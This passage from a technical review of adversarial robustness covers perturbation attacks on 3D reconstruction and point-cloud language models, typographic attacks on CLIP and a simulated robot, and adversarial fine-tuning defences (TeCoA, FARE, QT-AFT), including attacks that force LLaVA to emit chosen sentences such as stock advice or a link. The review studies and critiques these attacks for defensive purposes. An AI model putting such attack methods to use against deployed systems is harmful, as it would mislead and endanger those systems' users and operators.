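MVAP-G leads by a small margin in every setting except LLFF with 25 views, where PGD with 20 steps did slightly better, although the paper claims the best result in every setting. Its main advantage is speed, at 50 to 500 milliseconds per scene compared with 25 to 200 seconds for PGD. The PGD results matter more for judging VGGT's robustness. An ordinary attack with 20 steps does nearly as much damage as the specialised one, so the geometric outputs are not very robust to attack.

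The evidence that views must be coordinated is weaker than the design implies. Adding attention between views to the generator raised the Chamfer distance only from 1.68 to 1.75, averaged over inputs of one, two and four views. The benefit grew with the number of views. With 32 views, VGGT could recover fragmented but recognisable shapes when the generator lacked this attention.

The size of the errors is hard to interpret because a point cloud that shrank but kept its shape would also have a large Chamfer distance. However, the sample reconstructions show severe structural damage, and the same generator also degraded the depth maps and camera positions, which come from the same backbone.

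The other difficulty is that the paper doesn't state the budget, which is the largest change permitted. It does report a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure of how closely two images match, of 29.8 decibels between the original and altered photographs. This corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 8.3/255, so the budget must have been at least that large.

### Attacks on Gaussian splatting

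Gaussian splatting represents a scene as many soft, semi-transparent ellipsoids, each with a position, shape, opacity and colour. Software can draw the scene from any new viewpoint using these ellipsoids. The original method fits the ellipsoids to each scene separately. Newer feed-forward models use a neural network to predict them from a few photographs in one pass, and an attacker can differentiate through that network.

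*AdvSplat* (Qiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attacked three of these models, giving each model two input photographs per scene. Of the three, only DepthSplat requires known camera positions. The attack maximises the difference between the input photographs and the model's rendering from the same viewpoints. With 50 steps of white-box PGD at 8/255, the PSNR of new views on RE10K, a set of indoor and outdoor scenes, fell from 21.1 to 6.8 for DepthSplat, from 22.5 to 8.8 for NoPoSplat and from 18.9 to 10.2 for AnySplat. DepthSplat's typical pixel error rose from about 9% of the full brightness range to 46%.

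Some of the loss for the last two models may come from a displaced viewpoint. Both place the scene in their own coordinate system, which an attack can shift, so the renderer draws the scene from the wrong position.

Qiao and colleagues then assumed an attacker who can only submit photographs and see the results. Searching over every pixel would take too many attempts, so they divide the image into 8×8 blocks and use the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns. They alter only the nine broadest patterns out of 64. To estimate a gradient, they add a random change $u_m$ to these patterns, subtract the same change, and compare the two losses:

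$$\nabla \mathcal{L} \approx \frac{1}{2M\sigma}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\mathcal{L}_m^{+} - \mathcal{L}_m^{-}\big)\,u_m ,$$

where $\sigma$ sets the size of the trial changes. A second version avoids gradients. It samples 40 candidate perturbations, keeps the better half and draws the next candidates from a distribution fitted to them.

The table shows LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, on RE10K. Higher values mean a worse rendering. The transfer column uses the more damaging of the two other models as the substitute, and the black-box column uses the stronger of the two versions.

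| Model | No attack | Transfer | Black-box queries | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepthSplat | 0.228 | 0.406 | 0.581 | 0.594 |
| NoPoSplat | 0.165 | 0.310 | 0.549 | 0.692 |
| AnySplat | 0.271 | 0.454 | 0.588 | 0.658 |

Attacks that could only query DepthSplat did nearly as much damage as attacks with full access to the model, but they needed many queries. The gradient-estimating version uses 40 pairs of trial images in each of 10,000 rounds, or 800,000 runs of the model per attack. This would be impractical against a service that charged for each reconstruction or limited the number of reconstructions.

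Transfer attacks had little effect on PSNR, lowering it by at most 1.1 decibels, and Qiao and colleagues call them infeasible for these models. But the attacks caused between about a quarter and a half of the white-box damage as measured by LPIPS. Some of that damage may not be specific to the attack, because the comparison did not include random noise of the same size. Qiao and colleagues also used plain PGD on a single substitute model, and a method designed for transfer might do better.

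Damage can rise sharply with the perturbation budget. On one RE10K scene, PSNR under the gradient-estimating attack on DepthSplat fell from 23.7 at 2/255 to 6.0 at 4/255 and 4.4 at 8/255. It rose slightly to 7.2 at 16/255 because the renderings turned almost white and the real scene contained many pale pixels.

### Language models that read point clouds

PointLLM and GPT4Point connect a language model to an encoder for point clouds, so a user can ask what an object is or request a description. The models receive 3D coordinates directly instead of inferring shape from pixels. *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu and Cheung, 2026) tests whether this makes them harder to fool.

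Each object consists of 8,192 coloured points, which the attacker moves slightly. A pixel budget has no direct equivalent for points, because a few displaced points can stand out from a smooth surface. Liu and Cheung therefore penalise visible distortion and spread each movement over neighbouring points. They run ten rounds per object, raising the penalty after a successful attack and lowering it after a failed one.

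The vision attack changes the features that the encoder passes to the language model. The untargeted version pushes them away from the original features, and the targeted version pulls them towards those of another object. The caption attack targets the final text instead, making the correct description less likely or a chosen one more likely. GPT-4 judged whether the answers named the right kind of object.

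Untargeted attacks succeeded on 69.7% to 93.7% of objects, depending on the model, dataset and method, but targeted attacks succeeded on only 12.1% to 20.8%. Liu and Cheung contrast this with models that answer questions about ordinary images, on which targeted attacks often work well.

Liu and Cheung's follow-up experiment suggests that the attack's search was failing. When they removed all limits on how far the points could move, the targeted caption attack still succeeded on only 16.0% to 23.9% of objects. Yet an attacker with no limits could rearrange the points into the target object itself, which the model would often recognise. High classifier accuracy under very large perturbations indicates a weak attack for the same reason. When Liu and Cheung altered the encoder's output features directly, success rose to between 48.9% and 84.5%, so the language model is easy to steer once the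 attacker controls those features.

Liu and Cheung attribute the resistance to targeted attacks to the encoder, whose output changes irregularly as the points move. That would be gradient masking, so a gradient-free search would help show whether the resistance is real.

Three standard defences for point clouds, which discard points or rebuild the cloud from a sample, had little effect on untargeted attacks. The largest reduction in attack success rate was from 91.7% to 80.5%, even though the attacker had not adapted to any of the defences.

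## CLIP without any defence

Concept classifiers and depth networks need specially prepared labels or measurements. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, gets its extra supervision from captions that already exist on the web. It learned from 400 million image-text pairs and can sort photographs into classes it was not trained to recognise.

### Matching images with captions

CLIP consists of two networks. The vision encoder turns an image into an embedding $u$, and the text encoder turns a text into an embedding $v$ with the same number of dimensions. CLIP scales both to length 1, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Contrastive training takes a batch of $N$ pairs, and pushes each image towards its own caption and away from the other $N-1$ captions. It does the same for each caption and the images:

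$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\tau u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_j e^{\tau u_i\cdot v_j}} + \log\frac{e^{\tau u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_j e^{\tau u_j\cdot v_i}}\right].$$

The number $\tau$ is the logit scale, which sets how strongly a small difference in cosine counts.

Zero-shot classification uses the same comparison. The user writes a text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP predicts the class whose text has the highest cosine with the image. Suppose the logit scale is 100, and a picture of a dog has a cosine of 0.27 with the dog text and 0.22 with the cat text. The scores are 27 and 22, so the probability of "dog" is $1/(1+e^{-5})$, or about 99.3%. If an attack changes each cosine by 0.03, to 0.24 for the dog text and 0.25 for the cat text, the probability of "dog" falls to $1/(1+e)$, or about 27%, and CLIP predicts "cat".

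The gaps between measured cosines are also small. In images of simulated homes, Iranmanesh and Liu (*Not What You Asked For*, 2026) measured cosines of 0.28 to 0.30 for the object named in the text and 0.17 to 0.25 for other objects. The class texts act as the weights of a linear classifier, as in a concept bottleneck model, so the distance to the class boundary is the gap divided by the distance between the two text embeddings. If the dog and cat texts have a cosine of 0.7, their embeddings are √0.6, or about 0.77, apart, and an attacker can close a gap of 0.05 by turning the image's embedding less than four degrees. The training loss doesn't limit how far a faint change to the pixels can turn the embedding.

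### Robustness to changes of style

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains why language might help. An ordinary label picks one class from a list but doesn't describe the object's attributes or its relation to other classes, so a network can rely on superficial patterns in the pixels. Captions can include more of this information. The word "dog" also accompanies photographs, cartoons and sculptures, and a model that has to match all of them to similar texts might learn what they have in common.

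*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, tested it on natural distribution shifts, which are unmodified images that differ from ImageNet's in style, source or viewpoint. Standard networks are much less accurate on these images than on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP shrank this gap by up to 75%.

Resistance to adversarial perturbations is different from robustness to natural changes in images, such as a shift from photographs to sketches. A sketch of a dog is hard for many models, but it wasn't drawn to exploit a particular model's weaknesses. An attacker searches all the perturbations within a budget for the one that harms a particular model most, and can change the image in directions in which natural images rarely vary.

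Language may not be what makes CLIP robust to natural shifts. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions, a set of captioned ImageNet photographs, were no more robust to these shifts than standard networks. Since these models also had language supervision, the original CLIP's advantage must depend at least partly on its training images.

### Chosen perturbations

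Under white-box attack at a budget of 2/255, the accuracy of undefended CLIP falls to essentially 0%.

Standard networks do little better than CLIP. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP models with standard ImageNet classifiers of the same architecture. One pair used ResNet-50, and another used ViT-B/32, a vision transformer that cuts the image into patches of 32×32 pixels and processes them together. In the table, BIM is the iterated form of FGSM, and NES is a black-box attack that estimates gradients by querying the model. The last row gives the median size of the smallest successful perturbation, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

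| Test | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, CLIP | ViT-B/32, standard | ViT-B/32, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 76.1% | 59.9% | 78.7% | 63.4% |
| Art and other renditions | 35.1% | 60.5% | 44.7% | 69.3% |
| Sketches | 22.2% | 35.5% | 32.6% | 42.4% |
| BIM, white-box, 8/255 | 0.1% | 0% | 2.1% | 0% |
| NES, black-box, 8/255 | 57.9% | 30.5% | 72.0% | 41.0% |
| Median perturbation, BIM | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

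A budget of 2/255 is 0.0078 on this scale, about twice the median for the standard ViT-B/32 and four times the median for the standard ResNet-50. Both networks must therefore fail on more than half of the images at that budget, and probably on many more. CLIP's median is about a quarter of one brightness step. An ordinary image file can't record a change that small, so an attacker who had to save the image would need a slightly larger one.

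The medians may exaggerate the difference. CLIP mislabels more than a third of the unaltered images, and if those count as needing no perturbation, they lower its median. But the black-box attack also harmed CLIP more, reducing accuracy by about 22 percentage points for its ViT-B/32 and about 7 for the standard one. Transfer attacks, however, did less harm to CLIP's ResNet-50 than to the standard one, as would be expected if the substitute model was an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

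Changing the class texts does not protect CLIP either. Wang and colleagues used a gradient-guided search to find better texts, which raised clean accuracy slightly but left accuracy under iterative white-box attacks at or near zero. The attacker works through the vision encoder, which the new texts do not change.

CLIP's advantage on natural images is also narrower than the paper's summary implies. The ViT-B/32 version beat its standard counterpart on the renditions and sketches but was slightly or clearly behind on the other five natural test sets. CLIP was also generally less accurate than the standard networks on ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and similar corruptions. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the natural test images, or close copies, were in CLIP's training data. That data is unreleased, so they used a public dataset in its place and removed test images that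 resembled ones in it. Accuracy then fell on ImageNetV2, a second test set collected in the same way as ImageNet. This only weakly supports their suspicion, because CLIP had no advantage on ImageNetV2 to explain.

Improving a model's robustness to perturbations can reduce its robustness to difficult unmodified images. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, audited 22 models and found that adversarially trained versions of CLIP were less accurate than ordinary CLIP on ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs selected because standard networks misclassify them.

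### Adding language in other ways

Models compared images with descriptions of classes before CLIP existed. In attribute-based zero-shot learning, people describe each class by a list of properties, and a model learns to match images to these lists. It can then recognise a new class from its list alone. Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu (2020), in *A Deep Dive into Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning*, attacked a model that scores an image $x$ for class $y$ by

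$$F(x, y) = \theta(x)\, W^{\top} \phi(y),$$

where $\theta(x)$ holds image features from a ResNet-101, $\phi(y)$ holds the attributes of the class, and $W$ is a learned matrix. As in CLIP, the score is a product of an image vector and a class vector.

On the CUB bird photographs, FGSM with ε = 0.01 (about 2.6/255) cut accuracy on new classes from 54.5% to 18.5%. On AWA2, a set of animal photographs, accuracy fell from 62.0% to 14.8%. Stronger attacks would probably lower accuracy further, because FGSM takes only one step and Yucel and colleagues stopped the Carlini-Wagner attack after at most ten iterations. Their results show that attribute descriptions do not prevent attacks. They did not test a standard network for comparison, so the descriptions may still help a little.

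Gowda and colleagues do have such a baseline. They trained image classifiers on ordinary labels with help from a frozen language model, in two ways. Explicit guidance adds a term to the training loss that makes the similarities between image features match the similarities between the class descriptions:

$$L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{N^2}\,\|S_v - S_l\|^2 ,$$

where $S_v$ and $S_l$ hold the pairwise cosines of the image features and of the descriptions in a batch. The language model is not needed after training. Implicit guidance instead places a frozen block of the language model between the vision encoder and the classifier, and keeps it there.

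Gowda and colleagues attacked the classifiers with explicit and implicit guidance on CIFAR-10, using ten-step PGD at several budgets. The explicit version was more accurate than the baseline at every budget. The implicit version was less accurate at small budgets and more accurate at large ones. Gowda and colleagues take this as a sign of resilience to stronger attacks, but ten steps of PGD cannot rule out gradient masking, and the frozen block lies in the path of the gradient. They also trained the implicit version with a different optimiser, so language is not the only difference from the baseline. Explicit guidance changes only the training and produces a normal network, so its result is easier to trust, though AutoAttack could still shrink the gain.

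Both kinds of guidance made the classifiers rely more on shape and less on texture, but the similar shift from part labels gave no protection without adversarial training.

### When written words override the object

Training on language also gave CLIP a weakness that standard networks barely have. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues showed that sticking a handwritten label on an object can make CLIP identify the object as whatever is written on the label. They called this a typographic attack and attributed it to CLIP's multimodal neurons, which respond to a concept whether it appears as a picture or a written word.

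This is unsurprising given the training data. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (Wang, Zhao and Larson, 2025) cites a figure that half of the images in LAION-2B, a widely used set of captioned images, contain text. When a caption repeats words in the picture, a model can easily find the right match by reading them.

Unlike a small perturbation, a typographic attack changes some pixels a great deal, and a person can see and read the added text. The attacker needs no gradients or queries, and only has to know that the model can recognise text in images.

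Wang, Jia and colleagues compared CLIP models with standard networks by printing the name of a random wrong class at eight places on each ImageNet photograph. The CLIP models chose the printed class for 13% to 50% of the images, and the standard networks for 0.02% to 0.03%. The same test on CIFAR-10 is harder to interpret. A standard ResNet-50 chose the printed class for only 8% of the images, but its accuracy was just 13.9%, presumably because words cover much of a 32×32 image.

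In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,162 photographs, taken by nine people, of objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". For comparison, the dataset includes a copy of each photograph with the word painted over. Each model had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note. Across 99 models of the CLIP type, the word lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. OpenAI's largest model in the comparison, ViT-L/14-336, fell from 99.2% to 33.9%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing and means that it usually chose the word over the object.

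Individual models differ widely from the average. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ten ViT-B/16 models trained on different datasets, and accuracy on the attacked photographs ranged from 68.4% to 91.8%. One dataset was filtered to keep only the image-text pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored as a good match. The model trained on it reached 71.2%, compared with 88.7% for the unfiltered version. The filter probably kept more of the images that contain their own captions, which would train the new model to rely on written text. Models trained with SigLIP's loss, which is calculated separately for each image-text pair, averaged 75.8%, compared with 69.0% for CLIP models trained on the same data. The number of parameters made no clear difference.

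Westerhoff and colleagues also digitally added the same words to the cleaned photographs, and concluded that synthetic attacks are a good substitute for handwritten ones. The two kinds of attack agree on about 85% of images, but the digital words lowered accuracy by 36 percentage points on average, ten more than the handwriting did. Tests with digital text may therefore overstate the danger of a handwritten note.

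An attacker can, however, do better than unrelated words like those in SCAM. Wang, Zhao and Larson tried 579 one-word class names on ImageNet photographs that an open-source CLIP model had classified correctly. Words whose embeddings were already closer to the image's worked better, because they had to move the image's embedding less far. Choosing words by their similarity to the image raised the success rate by 21% over random choice, even though the attacker could use each word only once.

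### Switching off the heads that read

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced the effect to particular parts of the vision encoder. A vision transformer has a class token, a vector that collects information from the patches layer by layer and becomes the image's embedding. Each attention head collects some of this information by weighting the patches and adding the result to the class token.

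Hufe and colleagues first trained simple linear classifiers to read the object and the printed word from the class token after each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, whereas information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. They then scored every head by the share of its attention to the image that falls on text:

$$T = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_t(x)}{\sum_{t} A_t(x)},$$

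where $A_t(x)$ is the weight that the head gives to patch $t$ of image $x$. A few heads scored far above the rest, all of them in the later layers. Forcing such heads to look less at the patches weakened typographic attacks, and forcing them to look more strengthened the attacks. The heads therefore help cause the errors and do not merely respond to text.

The defence, Dyslexify, stops these heads from writing to the class token. It goes through the heads in order of their score and switches one off only if this improves accuracy on images with printed words. It stops when accuracy on clean images would drop by a percentage point, or when ten heads in a row bring no improvement. Dyslexify switched off at most 10.1% of the heads, and the model needs no retraining. The table shows accuracy before and after for five sizes of CLIP model. ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes,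 and RTA-100 contains photographs of objects with handwritten labels.

| Model | ImageNet-100 with printed words | RTA-100 | Clean ImageNet-100, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9% → 66.8% | 56.3% → 68.3% | 75.0% |
| ViT-L | 51.9% → 72.2% | 54.4% → 71.0% | 79.5% |
| ViT-H | 54.1% → 75.3% | 53.1% → 68.3% | 83.4% |
| ViT-G | 46.7% → 68.8% | 50.0% → 62.0% | 82.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9% → 78.6% | 61.0% → 72.9% | 84.7% |

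The largest gain on printed words was 22.06 percentage points, for ViT-G, and no model lost as much as one point on clean ImageNet-100. Losses elsewhere were slightly larger, up to 1.7 points on photographs of aircraft. The gains on handwriting were smaller but more informative, because Hufe and colleagues chose the heads using printed words. The defended models still mislabelled 27% to 38% of the RTA-100 photographs.

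An earlier defence, Defense-Prefix, learns an extra token to put before each class name and leaves the vision encoder unchanged. Neither it nor Dyslexify is clearly better. On ViT-L, Dyslexify did better on two sets of real typographic images but much worse on a third, with 60.6% against 82.8% for Defense-Prefix.

Hufe and colleagues did not run an adaptive attack, so their reported gains apply to text placed without knowledge of the defence. They argue that an adaptive attack is not feasible because adding text to an image is not differentiable, but an attacker can search without gradients, trying different words, fonts, sizes and positions against the defended model and keeping whatever works. Wang, Zhao and Larson already choose words this way using similarity scores, and Iranmanesh and Liu describe CHAI, an attack on navigating robots that optimises both the wording and the appearance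 of a sign.

Dyslexify can be useful where a system should never need to read text in an image. Hufe and colleagues tested a CLIP model that diagnoses skin lesions, and found that adding text to the pictures lowered its accuracy in detecting melanoma by up to 22%. Dyslexify recovered most of this loss. It is less suitable for a system that has to read road signs. It also protects only the class token, and many large vision-language models use the patch vectors too.

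### A robot that picks up the label

Iranmanesh and Liu tested a typographic attack on a robot in a simulated home. The robot had to find an object, pick it up and carry it to another place, and they put a sticker with the object's name on a surface along the route. The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 trials (67.8%). In 37 of these it took the sticker, and in the other three it took an object in front of the sticker.

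The rate depends heavily on how Iranmanesh and Liu built the test. The original robot software labelled objects with another network, which they consider immune to typographic attacks, so they added CLIP and let it overrule that network. They placed each sticker to be easily visible and closer to the robot's starting point than the real object, although they describe the conditions as hard for the attacker. The 59 trials were the only ones out of 1,199 in which the unattacked robot got at least as far as the final placement, so the experiment is weak evidence about robots in general.

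A brief error can last because the robot stores CLIP's labels in a 3D map and does not check them again. In several trials, the robot saw the sticker, kept exploring, and later returned to pick it up because the map still listed it as the target. CLIP overrode the other network when an object's cosine similarity with the requested name reached 0.28. Raising this threshold would not have solved the problem, because the real objects scored no higher than 0.30 and the stickers scored in the same range.

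## CLIP trained on adversarial images

Text supervision left CLIP as easy to fool as a standard network, so researchers turned to adversarial training. Repeating CLIP's original training on adversarial images takes a lot of computation. Most methods therefore fine-tune the finished model, training it briefly on a smaller dataset. They change only the vision encoder, because the attacker changes only the image. Keeping the text encoder unchanged lets the model still sort images into classes that were absent from the fine-tuning data.

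If a CLIP model trained on adversarial images resists attacks, its robustness may come entirely from the adversarial training or partly from the text. Two of the best-known methods allow a direct comparison, since one uses class names during fine-tuning and the other uses no text.

### With class names or without text

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced text-guided contrastive adversarial training, or TeCoA. For each ImageNet photograph $x$, PGD looks for an altered image $z$ that matches its class text as poorly as possible. The training then pulls $z$ back towards that text. With $\phi$ for the vision encoder, $v_k$ for the embedding of "A photo of a [class $k$]" and $y$ for the correct class, the loss is

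$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\, v_y)}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(z),\, v_k)}} .$$

This is nearly the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, except that the fixed class texts replace the learned weights of the last layer.

Mao and colleagues report an average robustness gain of over 31 percentage points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets. They also tried visual prompt tuning, which learns an addition to the input without changing the model's weights. Prompt tuning worked better than fine-tuning when the training used no text, but worse when it used text.

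Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out two weaknesses in TeCoA. The loss involves only the thousand ImageNet class texts, so nothing keeps the encoder useful for other classes. The loss also depends only on an embedding's direction, so training can change its length arbitrarily. This doesn't affect zero-shot classification, which ignores length, but it can affect the many large vision-language models that use CLIP's embeddings without rescaling them.

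Their alternative, FARE, keeps the embedding of every attacked image close to the one that the original CLIP encoder $\phi_0$ gives the clean image:

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \|\phi(z) - \phi_0(x)\|_2^2 .$$

The loss contains no labels or text. If it reached zero, the new encoder would treat clean images exactly as CLIP does, and any system built on CLIP could use it without retraining. Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that a small shift in the embedding of an image $x$ can change its cosine with any text $v$ only slightly:

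$$|\cos(\phi(x), v) - \cos(\phi_0(x), v)| \;\le\; \frac{2\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2}{\|\phi_0(x)\|_2} .$$

If an embedding moves by 1% of its length, its cosine similarity with each class changes by at most 0.02. The gap between two classes then shrinks by at most 0.04, so a gap of 0.05 stays positive.

TeCoA's loss changes CLIP's embeddings much more than FARE's does. On 500 ImageNet photographs, Schlarmann and colleagues measured the squared distance from the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image. With both models trained at 4/255, the average distance for clean images was 292.7 for TeCoA and 47.6 for FARE. Under an attack at 4/255, it rose to 335.0 for TeCoA and 81.9 for FARE, compared with 903.8 for undefended CLIP. On average, TeCoA's embedding of a clean photograph was therefore further from the original than FARE's embedding of an attacked one.

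FARE still benefits from language indirectly, because it preserves the embeddings of a model trained on captions. Comparing it with TeCoA tests whether text helps during adversarial training, but doesn't show what the captions contributed during pretraining.

### Equal robustness on new datasets

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L/14 with each loss for two passes through ImageNet, using ten PGD steps per image. This took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP originally. They then attacked 1,000 images from each dataset with the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and the average over 13 other datasets, which include cars, flowers, sketches and satellite photographs. The superscript in a model's name gives the perturbation limit used in training, so TeCoA⁴ was trained at 4/255.

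| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 datasets, clean | 13 datasets, 2/255 | 13 datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA² | 80.2% | 62.3% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE² | 74.2% | 46.1% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA⁴ | 75.2% | 60.6% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE⁴ | 70.4% | 52.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

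FARE achieves most of the robustness without using any text, so most of it must come from adversarial training. TeCoA⁴ leads FARE⁴ by 11 points on ImageNet at 4/255, but TeCoA learned from ImageNet's labels and FARE did not. Standard networks also train on these labels, so the lead is not evidence that language improves robustness.

On the other 13 datasets, FARE⁴ averages half a percentage point higher than TeCoA⁴ at 4/255. Most of this lead comes from PCAM, a dataset of medical images in two classes. FARE⁴ scores 50.0% on PCAM's clean images and 50.2% on attacked ones, about what it would score by giving every image the same label. Without PCAM, the averages are 31.0% for FARE⁴ and 30.9% for TeCoA⁴. Class names therefore add almost nothing to robustness on new datasets at this budget, and at 2/255 FARE⁴ is clearly ahead.

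The choice of loss matters more for clean accuracy. Averaged over the 13 datasets, clean accuracy is 12.0 points lower than CLIP's with FARE⁴ and 18.9 points lower with TeCoA⁴. It drops most on images that differ from those in ImageNet or belong to classes that are hard to tell apart. Accuracy on car models falls from 77.9% to 63.8% with FARE⁴ and 37.9% with TeCoA⁴. On satellite photographs, it falls from 62.6% to 18.3% with FARE⁴ and 22.5% with TeCoA⁴.

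FARE² keeps more clean accuracy than TeCoA² but is 6.5 points less robust at 4/255. FARE⁴ beats TeCoA² on the 13 datasets in both clean and robust accuracy, so FARE does more than trade robustness for clean accuracy. Its robustness varies widely by dataset. At 4/255, FARE⁴'s accuracy is 74.4% on STL-10, a set of ten everyday classes, and 2.6% on aircraft models.

Schlarmann and colleagues used a smaller encoder to check whether FARE looked good because they had trained TeCoA poorly. At a training budget of 1/255, their version of TeCoA was 53.2% accurate on ImageNet under attack at the same budget, compared with 35.8% for the published model of Mao and colleagues.

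### Captions and answers from LLaVA

LLaVA and OpenFlamingo are large vision-language models that pass the output of CLIP's vision encoder to a language model. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the encoder in both and left everything else unchanged. Their attack runs APGD through the whole system to make the correct caption or answer less likely.

The table shows results for LLaVA. Its COCO captions receive a CIDEr score, which measures how closely they match human-written captions and can exceed 100. VQAv2 contains questions about photographs, and its scores are percentages.

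| Vision encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA² | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 33.8 | 21.8 |
| FARE² | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| FARE⁴ | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

FARE⁴ gives better captions than TeCoA⁴ with or without an attack, but TeCoA⁴ scores about a point higher on questions about images attacked at 4/255. Both remain fragile, and an attack at 4/255 lowers FARE⁴'s caption score by 60%.

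Fine-tuning also causes mistakes on unaltered images. On questions about text in photographs, LLaVA's accuracy dropped from 37.1% to 27.6% with FARE⁴ and 20.7% with TeCoA⁴. On POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if a named object is in the picture, LLaVA's F1 score fell from 84.5 to 76.3 with FARE⁴ and 72.2 with TeCoA⁴. The F1 score accounts for both missed objects and false reports.

These robustness figures would have been much higher under an older attack. With FARE⁴ in OpenFlamingo, the COCO score at 4/255 was 55.6 under an attack that Schlarmann and Hein published in 2023, and 21.7 under the new one. The new attack starts with fast, low-precision runs and uses slower ones only on images that the fast runs fail to break, so it took 40 minutes instead of five hours.

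Systems that share a vision encoder also share its weaknesses. COCO images computed to fool OpenFlamingo at 4/255 lowered LLaVA's score to 25.5, although the two systems have different language models. When LLaVA used FARE⁴, it scored 108.8 on the same images. Schlarmann and colleagues conclude that the transfer attack no longer works, but they computed the images on undefended CLIP, which is a poor substitute for an adversarially trained encoder. A real attacker could use FARE's weights instead, since they are public.

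Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence, such as advice to sell stocks or a link to a website. They used six target texts with 25 images each. The attack on undefended CLIP succeeded every time, even at 2/255. At 4/255, it succeeded in 3.3% of attempts against TeCoA², 2.0% against FARE², and none against TeCoA⁴ or FARE⁴. The test used 10,000 APGD steps. With only 500, the attack on undefended CLIP at 2/255 would have succeeded 59.3% of the time, making CLIP appear partly robust.

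Making a model produce one exact sentence is much harder than making it describe a picture wrongly, so FARE⁴ can succeed completely here and still have large losses on captions.

### Captions instead of class names

A class name leaves out most of what a photograph shows, so TeCoA may be a weak test of what language can contribute. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, used detailed captions in their method, QT-AFT. A large vision-language model described every ImageNet training photograph in about 50 words. The loss for image $i$ then combines FARE with a contrastive term:

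$$L_i = \|\phi(z_i)-\phi_0(x_i)\|_2^2 \;-\; \lambda \log \frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z_i),\, t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(\phi(z_i),\, t_j)/\tau}} .$$

Here $t_i$ is the embedding of the image's own caption, the sum runs over all captions in the batch, $\tau$ sets how strongly cosine differences count, and $\lambda$ weights the text term. PGD maximises this loss, so it pushes the image's embedding away from both its original position and the caption's embedding.

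Removing the second term gives FARE, so comparing the two methods is the cleanest available test of the effect of text during fine-tuning. Waseda and colleagues also replaced the captions with class names or edited versions of the captions. They trained a ViT-B/16 with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and attacked it with AutoAttack at the same budget. The averages cover 16 datasets other than ImageNet.

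| Text used in fine-tuning | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | 16 datasets, clean | 16 datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FARE) | 50.6% | 20.0% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Class names | 58.0% | 26.9% | 49.7% | 23.3% |
| Full captions | 51.9% | 19.6% | 51.6% | 25.8% |
| Captions, nouns only | 55.4% | 20.9% | 51.1% | 25.6% |
| Captions without adjectives and adverbs | 50.5% | 19.9% | 51.1% | 24.3% |
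| Captions without nouns | 52.6% | 19.0% | 49.9% | 23.2% |
| Captions with shuffled words | 52.2% | 21.1% | 49.9% | 24.0% |

Captions add 3.4 points to robust accuracy on new datasets, and class names add 0.9. The gain from captions is evidence that language improves robustness, though part of it may come from the captioning model's own ability to recognize what is in the pictures. With a smaller captioning model that wrote shorter descriptions, robust accuracy was 24.7%.

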